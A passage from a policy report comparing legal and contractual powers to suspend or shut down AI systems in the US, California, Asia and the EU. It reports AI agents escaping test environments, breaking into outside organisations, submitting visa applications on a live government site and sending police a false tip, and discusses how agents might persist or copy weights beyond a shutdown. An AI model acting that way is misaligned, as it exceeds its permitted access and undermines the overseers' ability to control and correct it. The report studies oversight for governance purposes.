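A company might also argue that a shutdown violates its freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

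The government would have a stronger case for suspending a model that breaks into networks than one that gives unwelcome political answers. But a court might reject even a justified suspension if the procedure were poor. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case. If judges applied that rule to AI models, the bill would be vulnerable because the company would have to start the lawsuit while its model stayed off.

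### Where a running system can be halted

The bill distinguishes between stopping inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions), ending users' access, and suspending particular accounts. It also suggests milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or limiting its computing power. The choice matters because a halt in one place can leave the same activity running elsewhere.

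| Where the halt occurs | Who can usually carry it out | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One account | Developer | The same person's use of another account |
| All outside access | Developer | The developer's own use, including tests |
| Inference | Developer or the company hosting the model | Programs an agent has already started elsewhere |
| Computing power | Data-centre operator | Copies running in another data centre |
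| An agent's tools and network access | Deployer or the owner of the connected system | The model's work for everyone else |
| A downloaded copy | Whoever runs that copy | Every other downloaded copy |

Suppose a company's AI agent is trying to break into a bank. Suspending the company's account may stop the agent from receiving new instructions from the model. But if the agent has already installed an ordinary program on a rented server, that program can keep running without the model. Someone must then find the server, cancel its scheduled tasks and revoke any stolen passwords.

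NIST, NSA and CISA's federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), advises developers to map the ways an agent could keep running or communicate without permission. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance singles out channels an agent could use to run a model unmonitored or copy model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also recommends routing any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which would give the developer another place to halt the agent.

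Some work may be worth continuing after a model is shut down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about how a shutdown would affect businesses that depend on the model. The bill directs Homeland Security to consider switching to a backup system or an earlier version. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check which model their software would switch to, and whether any provider was still sending requests to the suspended models. Switching lets a hospital continue its paperwork, but if the danger lies in a task that several models can do, the replacement may pose the same danger.

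The bill would also require a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and operating data. Investigators would need the weights and data to find the cause, and the company would need the weights to restore the model. But someone could still steal the preserved weights, so even a complete shutdown would leave a security problem.

### California from SB 1047 to a state shutdown power

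California's legislature had already passed a shutdown requirement in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to stop training and shut down every copy, except those outside their control. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off customers' training and use of models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that it would curtail innovation, and formed a group of experts, according to CalMatters. The group's 2025 report left out the bill's shutdown requirement, according to Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms*. Later that year Newsom signed SB 53, which requires safety frameworks and incident reports but creates no power to shut down a model.

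Newsom's position changed in September 2026. The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols and apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. In the order, Newsom asked a new expert group, among other things, how companies and the state could ensure that dangerous models can be shut down.

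The resulting report came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its proposals. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and the order would stand while a court reviewed it. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

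SB 1047 would have required developers to install a shutdown switch and let state lawyers seek a court order if a developer broke the law. The new proposal would let the state order a developer to use the switch before any judge had ruled. That would be faster, and it would make the bill's definition of "emergency" much more important, because the word could mean anything from an attack in progress to a worrying test result.

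The report cannot give the state this power by itself. The new legislature, which convenes on 7 December 2026, would have to pass a bill. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will probably decide whether to sign it.

A California order could have worldwide effects because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. Waymo paused its freeway rides in several states after California restricted them. If a federal agency depended on a suspended model, the federal government would probably argue that a state can't interrupt its work. Congress could also override state AI laws, as the Senate draft of September would have done.

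The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause that overrides state safety laws. If it and a California law both passed, a company might need clearance from two governments before restarting a model, and one could refuse after the other had agreed. That could keep a safe model off for too long. But a second authority can act when the first fails to, as the Chinese and European aviation regulators did when they grounded the 737 MAX. The two laws could reduce the conflict by requiring the governments to share evidence and publish a joint list of repairs.

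### What the October reporting requirement binds firms to do

A government can't order a model stopped over an incident it doesn't know about. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. According to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. None of the applications were processed.

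The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, responded on 9 October by telling companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. It called this "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement.

The statement cites no statute or regulation, does not define "incident" or "immediately", and names no penalty. The only agreement it mentions is a memorandum with the leading AI companies, which appears to be the voluntary White House Accord. A task force can't create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one, so a court could not enforce the statement by itself.

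Later steps did not change this. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a reporting system. On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance listing ten voluntary practices, one of which is notifying the government. Officials were still discussing standards for developers on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

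| Source | What a company should report | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Task force statement, October 2026 | Any incident, immediately | No statute or penalty cited |
| Federal key practices, October 2026 | Incidents in which agents cross the limits set for them | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Binding |
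| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Binding from the start of 2027 |

Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes, and that no escape so far has clearly met the narrow state definition of a critical safety incident. The binding rules, which set deadlines, may therefore not cover the events that worry officials most. The federal statement does cover those events, but it is not binding.

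Companies may still comply because they fear another order like the one in June. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has also urged agencies to encourage reporting by limiting the regulatory liability of companies that report incidents. As Hoefer points out, a candid account of a failure could otherwise help someone sue or prosecute the company that wrote it.

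A reporting deadline helps only if the company notices the incident. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Even a 72-hour limit that began on discovery would have saved only days, because most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. A useful law would also set monitoring standards.

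Several bills in Congress could create a federal duty to report AI safety problems. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to report a covered incident to Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, describes another bill, under which developers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Secretary. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, explains a third, under which a new Commerce official would receive the reports. If Congress passed more than one, it would need to make sure the department receiving the warning could quickly reach the one with power to order a stop.

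### Powers already enacted in Asia

Korea has two relevant laws. Under the older one, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of a central government agency can request an emergency stop to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has a justifiable reason not to. The request is therefore close to an order, but the company is the first to judge whether its reason is good enough, and in a fast-moving emergency that judgement could decide the outcome.

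Korea's newer AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. If the science ministry finds that a company has broken the law, it can order the company to stop or correct the violation. A violation is easier to prove than a future danger, but a system can meet every legal duty and still be dangerous. The older law covers some of these cases. The maximum fine for ignoring an order under the newer law is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a large developer could easily pay instead of complying.

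Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, gives the authorities broader power. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or withdraw the system. The authorities can require a suspension, a recall or a new assessment "when necessary". Officials can therefore match the measure to the problem, and a new assessment could provide evidence that the system is safe to return to use. But "when necessary" gives companies very little basis for predicting or challenging an order.

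China's powers mostly concern services offered to the public. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, authorities can order a provider to correct a violation and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Separate rules on synthetic media let authorities suspend new registrations, updates or other services when they find a substantial information security risk, which the provider must then remove.

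The Chinese measures also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so the authorities could suspend a service over its political output. Controlling political content is one of the law's stated purposes, so they would not need to claim a safety reason. American critics of a broad emergency power fear that officials might use safety as a pretext to stop a system for political reasons.

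Korea also had a partial halt, though under its privacy law. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in Korea after the privacy regulator recommended it. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, so DeepSeek continued to process existing users' data. Downloads resumed in April.

### How the powers compare

| Power | Holder | Trigger | Target | Review | Conditions for return |
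|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | Commerce Department | National security concern, not specified in the letter | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Very limited under export law | None published |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | A large company's AI system, or some of its users or functions | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court; asking for reconsideration doesn't pause the order | None |
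| California report (proposal) | State government | Emergency | A company's model | Court review while the order stands | To be settled in legislation |
| Korea's older framework act | Head of a central government agency | Urgent harm to life or body | A technology or service in operation | General administrative law | None specified |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Science ministry | Violation of the act | The unlawful conduct | General administrative law | Correction of the violation |
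| Vietnam's AI law | Competent state authority | Serious incident, when action is necessary | An AI system | General administrative law | A new assessment, if the authority requires one |
| China's generative AI measures | The responsible regulators | Serious violation, or refusal to correct one | A public service | General administrative law | Correction of the violation |

The Korean and Chinese rules that respond to a violation give a company the clearest way to resume operating, because it knows what it has to correct. An emergency order is harder to lift if nobody yet knows the cause of the problem. One possible precedent is the October guidance in which NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. Developers make that judgement themselves under the guidance, but Congress could make these steps a condition for lifting an order and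 require an independent evaluator to confirm the repair. For a fault like the alleged Fable 5 bypass, the evaluator could repeat the original technique and close variations of it, then report whether the repaired model still gave attackers help they couldn't get from other models.

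## Suspension, withdrawal and recall under EU law

American and Asian powers to suspend or withdraw AI systems mostly belong to a government body. The EU's AI Act relies first on the people using a system, then on the company that supplied it, and on a public authority if they fail to act. Only the European Commission can act against general-purpose models, which the Act covers separately.

### A hiring tool, step by step

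Suppose a start-up sells software that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it. The Act classes such tools as high-risk. After some months, a recruiter notices that applicants with a career gap nearly always rank near the bottom, and that many of them are mothers returning to work.

| Who acts | What they can or must do | Trigger | Applies to the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human overseer (Article 14) | Can interrupt the tool | The overseer's judgement | From 2 December 2027 |
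| Supermarket, as deployer (Article 26) | Must suspend its own use | Reason to consider that the tool may present a risk | From 2 December 2027 |
| Start-up, as provider (Article 20) | Must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it | Reason to consider that the tool breaks the Act | From 2 December 2027 |
| Market surveillance authority (Article 79) | Must order a correction, withdrawal or recall, then act itself if the company does not | A risk and a breach of the Act | Since 2 August 2026, but only for rules already in force |
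| Market surveillance authority (Article 82) | Must order measures to remove the risk | A risk despite compliance | Probably from 2 December 2027 |

Under Article 14, the start-up must design the tool so that a person at the supermarket can bring it to "a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act never defines "safe state". For ranking software, the term might mean that nobody uses a half-finished ranking. The supermarket would also have to decide what to do about the applicants it had already turned away.

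The supermarket's own duty to suspend covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. But an employer can hardly notice racial bias in a tool without data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, lets deployers process such data when strictly necessary to detect bias, but doesn't require them to check for it.

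The start-up, by contrast, must correct or withdraw the tool if it has reason to think the tool breaks the Act. If the tool complies with the Act but presents a risk, Article 20 requires the start-up only to investigate the cause and inform the authorities. The supermarket could therefore have to suspend a compliant tool while the start-up went on selling it to other employers.

If the national authority finds that the tool is both risky and in breach, it gives the start-up at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. A large employer could use the tool to reject thousands of people in that time, but the authority can set a shorter deadline. If the start-up doesn't take adequate action, the authority must restrict the tool in its own country and notify the others. Unless another country or the Commission objects within three months, every national authority must then restrict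 it too, so a single authority can get a tool off the market across the EU.

### Risky but compliant, and what recall means

The hiring tool might meet every requirement in the Act and still rank returning mothers at the bottom of the list. Under Article 82, the authority must then require the start-up to take "all appropriate measures" so that the tool no longer presents the risk. The start-up can't defend itself by showing that the tool complies. Similarly, the FAA could ground the 737 MAX after finding its software compliant.

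A national measure has less effect across borders when the AI system is compliant. When the Commission upholds one country's measure against a non-compliant system, every other country must restrict that system as well. Perez notes that for a compliant system, the Commission decides only whether the national measure was justified, and may propose other measures.

Article 3(16) of the Act defines recall broadly, as any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, which lets authorities act against tools already in use. The supermarket could keep ranking applicants after a withdrawal, but with a recall order the authority could make the start-up switch the tool off in every customer's account.

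An authority can also restrict or recall a high-risk system under Article 83 if its provider persistently fails to supply the required documentation or safety mark. Such a failure may be far easier to prove than discrimination.

### What the EU postponed

Most of this sequence is not yet in force. The amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. They postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. These will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. As reasons for the delay, the European Union cited late technical standards and slow progress in setting up the national authorities and the bodies that would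 check compliance.

The authorities' own powers under Articles 79, 82 and 83 began on schedule on 2 August 2026. But Article 82 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a hiring tool high-risk have not started, so an authority would struggle to use it before December 2027. Authorities can already use Article 79 against breaches of rules in force. For example, the Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, and Commission guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. An authority could order the tool off the market today if it scored applicants' emotions from video interviews, but could not do so under the Act just because it marked down career gaps.

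Other laws partly cover the interval. Applicants can sue for discrimination, as Deliveroo's riders did through their unions. Data protection authorities can restrict or ban the processing of personal data, which can amount to a stop order. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later, after the authority had published a list of conditions.

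The European Union also exempted older systems. If the start-up sells its first copy before December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private employer's tool has no such deadline. Read literally, the exemption also means that Articles 79 and 82 do not apply to such a tool, except for banned practices. This gives providers a reason to leave a flawed design alone, although most software companies would find it hard to sell a product they could never substantially improve.

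### How ready the authorities are

EU countries had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, found that by March 2026 the Commission's public list of national contact points had entries for only 8 of the 27 countries, the latest count available. The count may understate readiness, since a country can choose an authority before it appears on the list, but being listed doesn't show that an authority has anyone who can test a hiring tool.

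Ireland has divided the work among 15 existing regulators, which it named as competent authorities in September 2025. Its 2026 legislation provides for a national AI Office to coordinate them. Regulators who already know a sector should recognise a harmful tool sooner than a new agency would. But 15 bodies can't each hire a team of machine-learning engineers, so the arrangement will depend heavily on how well the AI Office is staffed.

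The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems in place of national authorities. It would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, but a national authority would supervise one that a start-up built on OpenAI's model. In both cases, a national authority would supervise the supermarket. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must answer within four months.

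The AI Office can enforce its orders against these systems with daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover. For a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover, that is up to €5 million a day.

### Complaints, equality bodies and courts

A rejected applicant who believes a tool breaks the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. According to Perez, the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Because the right to complain depends on an infringement rather than on harm, an applicant treated unfairly by a fully compliant tool would have no formal ground for complaint, even though Article 82 exists for that situation. The authority could still treat the applicant's letter as useful evidence.

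*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act gives no private right to sue. However, the Act is now on the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions, in which a court can order a company to end an unlawful practice. Such an action would suit a faulty shopping assistant better than a hiring tool, because a job applicant is probably not acting as a consumer.

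Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, cannot issue stop orders under the Act. They can obtain documents about a high-risk system and, if those are not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The authority must also consult the relevant body before using Article 82. Under the EU's amendments, requests for documents go through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. This gives companies one point of contact, but an equality body in a country without a working authority may have nobody to ask. The equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws to question a company directly.

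Companies have stronger rights than applicants who ask an authority to act. An authority must state the exact grounds for its order and, unless the matter is urgent, normally give the company at least ten working days to respond beforehand. In June, the US government gave Anthropic neither exact grounds nor this time to respond. National courts review national orders, while the Court of Justice of the European Union reviews decisions by the AI Office and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Challenging a decision at the Court of Justice doesn't suspend it unless the court grants a suspension. The Act doesn't give applicants whose requests are rejected a matching right to have a court review the authority's failure to act, though national law may.

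### Powers over general-purpose models

Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but no one could enforce them for the first year. From 2 August 2026 the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Providers of the most powerful models have the heaviest duties. They must identify and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks to society at large.

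The Commission can begin by asking for documents. If they are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. That access is important because, as *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues, adding documents to a process the provider controls does not necessarily provide independent verification.

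Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. The dialogue is optional, so a provider can't use it to delay a decision.

A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

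The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 lets it request restriction, withdrawal or recall whenever that is necessary and appropriate. The Commission could therefore act before any disaster, which the US Homeland Security secretary could not do under the AI Kill Switch Act. However, this standard is so broad that providers have little idea what would lead to a recall.

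The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models, so it is also unclear what recalling a model would involve. A provider could cut off European access to a model on its own servers, but not to downloaded copies. These measures concern the European market, so a company that withdrew a model from sale could keep running it in its own laboratory.

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that most leading Western AI companies, though not Meta, signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the rules. Perez notes that the code commits them to hold back, withdraw or recall a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, but each developer judges for itself whether they are.

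### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns the summer's AI escapes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model under test gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Office found the documents inadequate and sent formal requests for information. One subject of the requests was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

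On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It had asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations, which bears on whether the breaches posed a systemic risk in the EU.

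The Act may not cover these incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion puts testing outside the Act's scope. But Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Commission could draw two arguments from the wording. The weaker one is that the exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real organisations. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and neither company intended its agents to get out. The stronger argument rests on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. This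 could cover an internal test of a model already on sale in the EU. A model that had never left the laboratory may not count as a general-purpose model under the Act, so this argument depends heavily on which models were running.

The Commission can fine either company for the escapes only if the lawyers are wrong, and even then the fine would come months after the agents had done their damage. Neither outcome would give the Commission a clear power to halt a dangerous test while it was running.

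### Who must be told and who must act

Perez criticises the Act for setting the order in which people must be told about a danger but not the order in which they must act. This criticism is overstated for a simple ranking tool, because once the postponed rules apply, the supermarket will have to suspend its use, the start-up will have to correct a breach, and the authority will have to step in if the start-up does not. *Regulating AI Agents* likewise finds that the Act explicitly makes authorities responsible for measures such as recall after a serious incident with a high-risk system. The Act leaves the response to the Commission's discretion only for general-purpose models.

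The criticism is much stronger for an AI agent whose parts run on several companies' computers. Suppose the hiring tool also sends emails, and the supermarket suspends it at noon, after the start-up's server has scheduled 300 rejections for that evening. The supermarket must notify the start-up, but no article requires anyone to confirm that the emails were cancelled. If the start-up has to report a serious incident, it may have up to 15 days.

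Responsibility can also pass to a company that can't carry it out. If the supermarket put its own name on the tool, it would become the provider, with the duty to disable or recall software that still ran on the start-up's server. Perez argues that the start-up's remaining duty to help is meant for checking compliance, not stopping the tool. The European Union's amendments strengthen that duty. The start-up must disclose known failure modes and give technical access, and faces fines if it refuses. Its help must also enable the supermarket to meet its obligations under the Act, which arguably include disabling the tool. But the text describes technical access only for purposes such as testing and validation, so the start-up could dispute that it has to help disable the tool.

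Nobody appears to have replied directly to Perez's October 2026 article, but the amendments provide part of an answer. An operator that the AI Office finds in breach must now describe the measures it has taken to comply, once they are in place. A national authority could go further in its own orders by naming what each company must switch off, setting a time for each step and demanding proof. But in the first hours, before any authority knows of the problem, the supermarket could make the start-up cancel those emails only if their contract gave it that right.

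## Powers held by buyers, deployers and developers

A contract can oblige a supplier to help stop its AI before any regulator gets involved, but only if the buyer negotiated that obligation.

### Clauses that give a buyer power

A hospital can usually turn off its own sepsis alerts without asking anyone. Its contract with the supplier determines what that will cost, what the hospital can find out beforehand and what the supplier must do next.

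| Clause | What the buyer gains | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed metrics | A definition of failure that both sides accepted in advance | The supplier answers a bad result with better figures of its own |
| Audit access | The scores, logs and version history needed for a test | The buyer can't tell a faulty model from a change on the wards |
| Notice of model changes | Time to test a new version before staff rely on it | Performance drops overnight and nobody knows why |
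| Suspension without penalty | A pause during which fees stop | The buyer pays for a tool it has switched off |
| Termination | A permanent way out | The buyer is tied to the tool until the contract ends |
| Help in moving away | Usable data, and service until a replacement is ready | Leaving is so disruptive that the buyer stays |

Suppose a hospital pays $10,000 a week for its sepsis tool. If fees continue during a suspension, the hospital pays $80,000 over eight weeks for a tool it isn't using, which gives it a financial reason to keep the alerts on. If fees stop, the supplier loses that $80,000 and has a reason to repair the tool quickly. But a hospital short of money could suspend a sound tool just to save the fee, so the right to suspend should depend on evidence of a problem.

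### A draft for the sepsis tool

In plain words, the main terms might be:

1. "Sepsis" means the Sepsis-3 definition. The tool has caught a case only if it raised an alert before a clinician ordered antibiotics.
2. The hospital's quality department checks every 100 consecutive cases. The supplier provides all scores and version numbers within five working days.
3. If the tool catches fewer than 50 of the 100, or a patient suffers serious harm after a missed alert, the hospital may suspend the tool at once. Fees stop until it returns to service.
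4. If the tool catches fewer than 50 in two batches running, the hospital may end its contract for this tool and keep the rest of its records system.
5. The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new version. The hospital may test it silently first, and may keep the old version for six months.
6. When the hospital suspends the tool, the supplier cancels any messages or orders the tool has already scheduled and confirms this in writing within an hour.
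7. If the contract ends, the supplier hands over the hospital's data in a common format and keeps the tool running for up to 90 days if asked.

The third and fourth terms require less evidence for a pause than for a permanent exit. If the tool really catches 60 percent of cases, it will fall below 50 percent by chance in about 1.7 percent of batches, so the hospital will occasionally suspend a sound tool. The chance of two such batches in a row is about one in 3,600. A tool that has slipped to catching 45 percent of cases has about an 82 percent chance of failing any one batch and about a 67 percent chance of failing two in a row.

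A small hospital with 300 sepsis cases a year would wait four months for each batch, so the third term also allows suspension after a single grave case. The fourth term matters because many hospitals get their sepsis tool as part of a much larger records system, and a hospital that could drop the tool only by replacing the whole system would almost never do so.

Few hospitals could get all seven terms. CommonSpirit, with 150 hospitals, could walk away from a vendor over patient data, but a single rural hospital has little bargaining power. It could buy jointly with other hospitals or copy terms that a larger buyer has already won. Even a perfect contract would protect only the hospital that signed it, unless the contract let that hospital share its test results with the supplier's other customers.

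### The federal duty to discontinue

The US government's rules for its own agencies include a duty to stop using some AI systems. The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing and an impact assessment before deployment. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A sepsis alert in a veterans' hospital would probably qualify.

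Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and they must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that doesn't comply. A missing impact assessment is much easier to prove than harm to patients, so it is fairly clear when this rule applies. But a tool can pass every procedural check and still work badly. In that case the memo requires only a plan to discontinue AI that is not performing at "an appropriate level", and the agency decides what level is appropriate.

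Each agency's Chief AI Officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must recertify each waiver every year and report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. The agency normally has to publish a summary.

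These conditions make waivers visible, but the officer who grants them is also responsible for promoting AI. A White House fact sheet described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Biden administration's 2024 memo also provided for waivers, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The duty has other gaps. Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a veteran harmed by a non-compliant tool could not use it to make the hospital switch the tool off. PolicyRisk, an anonymous reference wiki, still listed the memo as in force in May 2026, but the evidence that it remains in force is thin.

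The National Law Review explains that a companion memo requires federal AI contracts to let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks. The memo only encourages agencies to make vendors reassess their systems and correct changes in performance. A federal buyer should therefore be able to find out that a tool has got worse, but may have no right to have it fixed. If an agency has no access to the model itself, M-25-21 lets it send test data to the vendor and accept the results, so the vendor tests its own system.

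### California's procurement order

California has focused on which companies may sell to the state. *Executive Order N-5-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 March 2026, gave officials 120 days to recommend new certifications for contractors. In them, companies would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations.

The order also called for reforms to the state's powers to suspend contractors or declare them ineligible, so as to avoid contracts with any entity that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Requiring a court finding protects companies from officials' prejudices, but the case may take years, and the state could keep buying in the meantime. An agency whose existing tool starts to fail would still have to rely on its contract.

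Under one provision, if the federal government designates a company a supply chain risk, the state's chief information security officer reviews the decision. If the officer finds the designation improper, the state issues guidance so that its agencies can keep buying from the company. Read literally, the provision applies only to new designations, which would exclude the defence department's designation of Anthropic less than four weeks earlier.

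### Anthropic and the US defence department

A supplier can restrict its customers by setting terms of use, training a model to refuse certain tasks, or cutting off access. The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was partly about which of these powers Anthropic had.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the defence department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude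 was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Formal supply chain risk designations followed within days, and the Defence Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

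The department feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence did not support this fear for Claude Gov, the version built for national security work. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a model once it was deployed. It has more control over its commercial models, whose safeguards can intervene during use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial version that refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to fix this.

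### Two courts and two statutes

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process beforehand. One of the designations relied on a procurement statute about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that the statute did not apply to Anthropic. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. The day after the designation, a senior defence official had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

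The department had also acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review actions under that law, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it stops performing a function, whatever the motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department could not keep using an old version forever.

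Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had made the same point at the hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said that AI would be "totally different" in three months. A supplier with no kill switch can therefore still have power over a customer that depends on its next model.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" required deliberate deception, because the statute lists it alongside words such as "sabotage", and that an openly stated restriction is not deceptive. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labelled a security threat.

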